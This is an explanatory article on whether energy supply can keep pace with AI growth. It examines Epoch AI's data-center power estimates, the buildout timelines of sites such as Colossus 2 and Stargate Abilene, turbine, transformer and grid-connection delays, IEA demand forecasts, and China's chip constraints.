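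The supply of sunlight won't limit solar power soon, but building the equipment to collect it is difficult. Goodall put the solar energy reaching the Earth at 6,000 times the energy the world uses. At 30 percent growth a year, a 6,000-fold increase would take 33 years.

The economy could grow by 30 percent a year with less energy if each unit of output needed less. Vinding's argument that economic growth requires energy growth depends on how far the energy needed per unit of output can fall.

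| Yearly fall in energy per unit of output | Growth of energy use, per year | Doubling time | Time to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 3% | 26% | 3.0 years | 9.9 years |
| 10% | 17% | 4.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 4% | 18 years | 59 years |

To keep energy growth at the postwar record of 4 percent a year, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 20 percent every year, or by almost 90 percent in a decade. Most of the technologies in Smil's *IEEE Spectrum* column improved by 1.5 to 3 percent a year, and gains at that rate would barely help.

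Computing has improved faster than that. NCEA reports that AI hardware became roughly a thousand times more energy-efficient over the past decade, so the energy needed for a given calculation halved about every year. If the extra output were mostly things computers produce, such as software, designs and advice, the economy could perhaps grow far faster than its energy use. But the same study reports that physical systems make up 80 percent of the economy, and that the energy used to train AI models rose a thousandfold in about six years despite the better chips, because companies did so much more computing.

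NCEA also expects AI to raise energy use indirectly, by making people richer. It estimates that an extra $10 trillion of American output over a decade would use the equivalent of five billion barrels of oil, which it calls "far greater" than the energy needed to power the AI. Its own figures don't support that comparison. Five billion barrels is about 8,500 TWh, or 850 TWh a year over the decade, and NCEA expects digital technology to need as much as 1,000 TWh a year of additional electricity by the early 2030s.

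### If AI does the building

People who expect explosive growth can respond to the historical record as they respond to Vinding, by arguing that AI and robots would do the building, including in the factories that make robots. Some forecasters have discussed a thousandfold rise in energy use within ten to twenty years, which would require annual growth of 41 to 100 percent. Fruit flies are a loose biological precedent, since a population of them can double its mass in a few days.

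Skeptics answer that a large power plant takes five to ten years to build, and that a perfect blueprint is of little use without the tools to carry it out and the factories to make those tools. The time per plant matters less than it seems, because builders can work on many plants at once, but fast growth requires far more construction at once than slow growth does. If each plant takes five years and capacity grows by 30 percent a year, the plants under construction at any moment must have 1.3⁵ − 1 = 2.7 times the capacity of all the plants in operation. At 3 percent growth the figure is 0.16. With a construction time of one year, growth of 30 percent would require only 0.3. Faster construction would therefore help a great deal, and AI might well speed it up somewhat.

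For explosive growth, though, the reply assumes much more than good software. Robots would have to do nearly every physical job, because any job that still needed scarce human workers would hold up the rest. The supply chain from mines to turbine factories would have to double every two or three years, along with the robots themselves, and governments would have to grant land and permits at the same pace. This is all possible in principle, but people have to build the power plants for the AI that comes before the robots. Human crews will do most of the construction for the forecast 50 or 100 GW by 2030, using equipment that manufacturers already sell.

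## How fast has power for AI data centers been built so far?

Three American data centers passed one gigawatt in 2026, each within two and a half years of the first land clearing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in late November that the 99 sites in its database could together draw 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Most of the sites opened in 2024 or later.

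### Estimating power from above

AI companies often keep the capacity of their sites to themselves, so Epoch works it out from satellite images, building and air quality permits, and whatever the companies disclose. Cooling equipment is the best clue in the images, because nearly all the power that enters a computer leaves it as heat and the machines that remove the heat stand outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two formulas:

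IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power feeds the computers alone, while facility power also covers cooling and electrical losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch assumes it is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site. When Epoch knows how many chips a building holds, it estimates IT power more reliably by multiplying that number by the server power per chip.

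Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 946 MW means the true value is probably between about 680 and 1,320 MW. Dates are also uncertain, because when Epoch AI has no direct evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the Abilene site in Texas at 0.6 GW. Five days later, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI halved that figure because Oracle had implied in a post that only two of the buildings were running.

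### Five sites, one year later

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. It estimated that they would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The one-year figure was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

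A year later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 at 946 and Stargate Abilene at 824. The forecast used facility power, and by that measure the three sites come to about 1,240, 1,320 and 1,180 MW, so all three had passed a gigawatt.

| Site | Land clearing began | Forecast date for 1 GW | Facility power reached | Delay |
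|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1.09 GW in March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | February 2026 | 1.3 GW in June 2026 | 4 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | July 2026 | 1.2 GW in November 2026 | 4 months |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | May 2026 | 0.8 to 0.95 GW in November 2026 | not there yet |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | March 2026 ("borderline") | 0.75 to 0.9 GW in June 2026 | no further growth planned |

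Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, grew from 626 to 910 MW of IT power in March when five more buildings started up, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts that site at 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. The Abilene date is the least certain of the three. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, or 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates from the pace of earlier buildings that the last two started operating around November 1.

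Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) shows 636 MW of IT power and no further expansion, so that forecast was too high, though Epoch had called the site borderline. Prometheus is harder to judge because part of its shortfall is a correction. In April, Epoch stopped counting six of its buildings after learning that they were not the AI facilities it had taken them for. The rest of the shortfall looks like a real shortage of power. By the end of August, twelve of the tents that Meta uses as quick data center buildings looked complete but had no electricity from the gas plants meant to supply them. In *Meta Prometheus* (2026), Epoch AI expects one power plant to bring six of them into use by the end of November, and the other six to wait until mid-2028 for another plant.

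A delay of two to four months is short for projects that take one to two and a half years. As a forecasting result, it is less impressive, because Epoch was predicting only two to eight months ahead and most of the buildings were already standing. Two of the five sites still have not reached the mark.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a 1 GW cluster with a million H100-equivalents in 2026 did well. His power figures include cooling, so they should be compared with the power of the whole facility. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, and Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents in June. By late November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, or roughly 1.7 GW for the facility. However, Aschenbrenner was forecasting a cluster for training one model, and three companies share Colossus 2.

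His next step, 10 GW in 2028, looks doubtful. The largest site Epoch expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power, or around 3 GW for the whole facility. Epoch lists only projects already under construction. Colossus 2 took fifteen months, so a company could still start another site and finish it in time, but that site would have to be three times as large as anything now planned.

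Power has also grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while its *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Aschenbrenner assumed that both would double about every seven months. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI (2026) expects the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, to hold 3.6 million H100-equivalents by late 2028 on about 2 GW, or 0.55 kilowatts each, while Aschenbrenner assumed one kilowatt each. At 0.55 kilowatts each, his 10 million H100-equivalents would need 5.5 GW.

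### Where the power came from

xAI relied on gas turbines and a state border. People in Memphis objected to more gas generation in their area, so the company bought a former Duke Energy plant six miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators there let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The first seven could deliver about 245 MW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculated that xAI had built in six months what took OpenAI and its partners fifteen at Abilene. The company had done something similar at Colossus 1, which started up four months after the first mobile generators arrived. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that aerial photos showed 35 turbines there at the peak, where the original permit covered 15.

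At Abilene, the developer Crusoe used turbines derived from jet engines because buyers had to wait years for large combined-cycle machines. Texas approved Crusoe's permit for a 360 MW plant in six days. Abilene also had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and later expanded, which could supply the first two buildings while Crusoe worked on a larger substation.

New Carlisle runs on grid power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, published in June 2026, also dates the site's first gigawatt to March, based on a separate analysis of satellite images. It points out that grid power came sooner than power from jet engines. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but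 not the chips, compared with $9 to $11 billion for a typical building shell with a power supply. A comparison of two sites doesn't prove that the grid is generally faster, and many developers cannot get a grid connection like the one Amazon had.

Training and running AI models causes large, rapid swings in power demand, which batteries can follow better than gas plants. Colossus 2 has a large battery facility, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

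Some data centers could also get power sooner by agreeing to use less of it when demand is high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes deals in which a site sharply cuts its load for 1 to 5 percent of the time, or 4 to 18 days a year, in return for power that the supplier could not otherwise have offered. The owner has to leave expensive chips idle on those days, but that may cost less than waiting years for a full connection.

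Several of these shortcuts depended on existing infrastructure, such as an old power plant site or a substation with spare capacity, and the supply of such sites is limited.

### Stargate beyond Abilene

Stargate, a $500 billion program led by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, has seven US sites with more than 9 GW of planned facility power. In April 2026 only Abilene was running. Epoch then gave the other six as follows:

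| Site | Planned facility power | Construction began | Power source | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | onsite gas | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | onsite gas | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | onsite, type unknown | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | grid | Q4 2028 |
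| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | grid | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | grid | unknown |

In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity to other sites. Microsoft then signed up with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 MW. Because another buyer wanted the power, the change delayed OpenAI's schedule at Abilene more than it delayed total construction.

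By Cleanview's count, Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation. They have ordered more than 670 piston engines, totaling 2.58 GW, for the Shackelford site alone, and they plan to install 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which had mostly powered single buildings, at the New Mexico site. Most of Stargate's capacity therefore still depends on equipment that nobody has run at this scale. In March, New Mexico's Land Office also blocked the pipeline that would have brought gas to the New Mexico site.

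### Demand to 2030

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the electricity use of all data centers at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand. The increase is 465 TWh, or 53 GW of continuous power. Epoch's sites typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. At those rates, the increase would require 66 to 88 GW of capacity, somewhat less than the 100 GW worldwide that Smil discussed in his webinar.

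Data center electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for electricity demand as a whole, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent. The agency's projection to 2030 implies much slower growth, about 14 percent a year for all data centers and 25 percent for AI-focused ones. The projection is based on expected server shipments. The agency says shortages make the more aggressive scenarios less likely before 2030, but it thinks demand could exceed its central case after that.

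In this IEA projection, AI-focused data centers worldwide would use about 465 TWh in 2030. Aschenbrenner's figure for the United States alone was about nine times as high.

The agency also estimates that if AI made the economy grow faster, this would add only 1 to 4 percent to world energy demand in 2035, because most of the growth would come in services and in rich countries. The estimate assumes an ordinary productivity boost, so it is of little use for predicting energy demand if growth became explosive.

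Onsite gas may supply 15 to 27 GW for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Only about a fifth of the onsite gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had begun land clearing or construction. To be reliable, an onsite plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center uses, because machines break down and demand swings. Shackelford's engines have 29 percent more capacity than its planned load, just below that range. Developers have also signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier. The first will not run until around 2030, which fits Smil's doubts about these reactors.

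### Turbines, transformers and permits

Smil was right that companies can install gas turbines within months, but getting them now takes much longer. Orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA reports that delivery could take around five years, so a company that orders a large turbine today may not receive it before 2031. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle turbines. It says that the three main manufacturers, which lost money after a gas boom in the early 2000s, do not plan to expand production much. Developers turned to jet-engine turbines, but the wait for those soon grew too.

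Transformers take two to three years. Both the grid and onsite plants need them, so onsite generation offers no escape from that queue.

A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. In Northern Virginia the wait has grown from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking requests. In Texas, large users were waiting for 63 GW of connections in December 2024, 130 GW in April 2025 and more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Data centers made up about three-quarters of the 2024 queue. Many of the projects will never go ahead, but the grid operator has to study them along with the serious ones.

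Local opposition is harder to measure. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Since then, Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan Stargate site. Columbia Business School (2026) reports that local moratoria, along with grid queues and rising household bills, are pushing developers toward onsite power. That can move the dispute to another permitting agency. In New Jersey, a developer building for Microsoft secured 400 MW of cruise-ship engines and then repeatedly failed to get an air permit.

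These delays are much shorter than the 50 to 75 years of Smil's energy transitions, but a five-year delay is long enough to make a forecast for 2030 wrong. The delays also affect developers unequally, because a company that ordered turbines in 2024 can build on schedule while its competitors wait.

### Forecasts of demand can fail too

The energy analyst Amory Lovins thinks the greater danger is building too much. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Investors believed the claim and paid for hundreds of unneeded power plants. Data centers now use 4 to 5 percent of US electricity.

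Lovins sees the same pattern in AI. Future demand is the product of many uncertain quantities, including how many people will use AI, what they will pay, and how much energy each task takes. He puts the improvement in AI's energy efficiency at fourfold a year, and the IEA reports that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Utilities also have reasons to promote large projects, and developers apply in several places for power they will use in at most one.

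The Texas queue supports Lovins's warning, but growth in actual use so far does not. Data centers' consumption rose about as much in 2025 as the IEA had projected, despite efficiency gains, because more people used AI and newer uses, such as AI agents and video, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Lovins also cites an expectation that data centers will account for 5 to 10 percent of growth in world electricity use to 2030, which is consistent with the IEA's figure of slightly less than 10 percent. His warning applies best to local utilities that plan around connection requests and to the most extreme national forecasts. If those forecasts fail for lack of customers, the slow pace of energy systems will not be the reason.

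### Power without chips

China has plenty of electricity. Epoch estimates that 30 GW for AI would take about 2.5 percent of China's average power generation, half the share it would take in the United States. Yet Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in the summer, and about 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's late-November figure.

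Horinger has 170 MW of IT power, 18 percent of the 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Its chips are also less efficient, so each megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents, 41 percent of the 1,180 at Colossus 2. Together, these differences leave Horinger with about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A shortage of chips probably explains much of the difference in power, since Huawei can obtain far less of the high-bandwidth memory its chips require than Nvidia can. Epoch AI puts the gap in usable memory at 73-fold in 2026. Horinger is only one site, and Epoch's data include a Chinese site with more power, VNET's Bayin Ulanqab, at 221 MW.

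Memory supply also limits American companies, though less severely. According to the IEA, the world's factories can make enough memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Including cooling and losses, those servers need about 32 GW of facility power. The forecast of 100 GW worldwide by 2030 is 20 GW a year, so there is enough memory for it. Aschenbrenner's path for total AI power would add nearly 200 GW a year between 2028 and 2030, about six times what today's memory factories could support.
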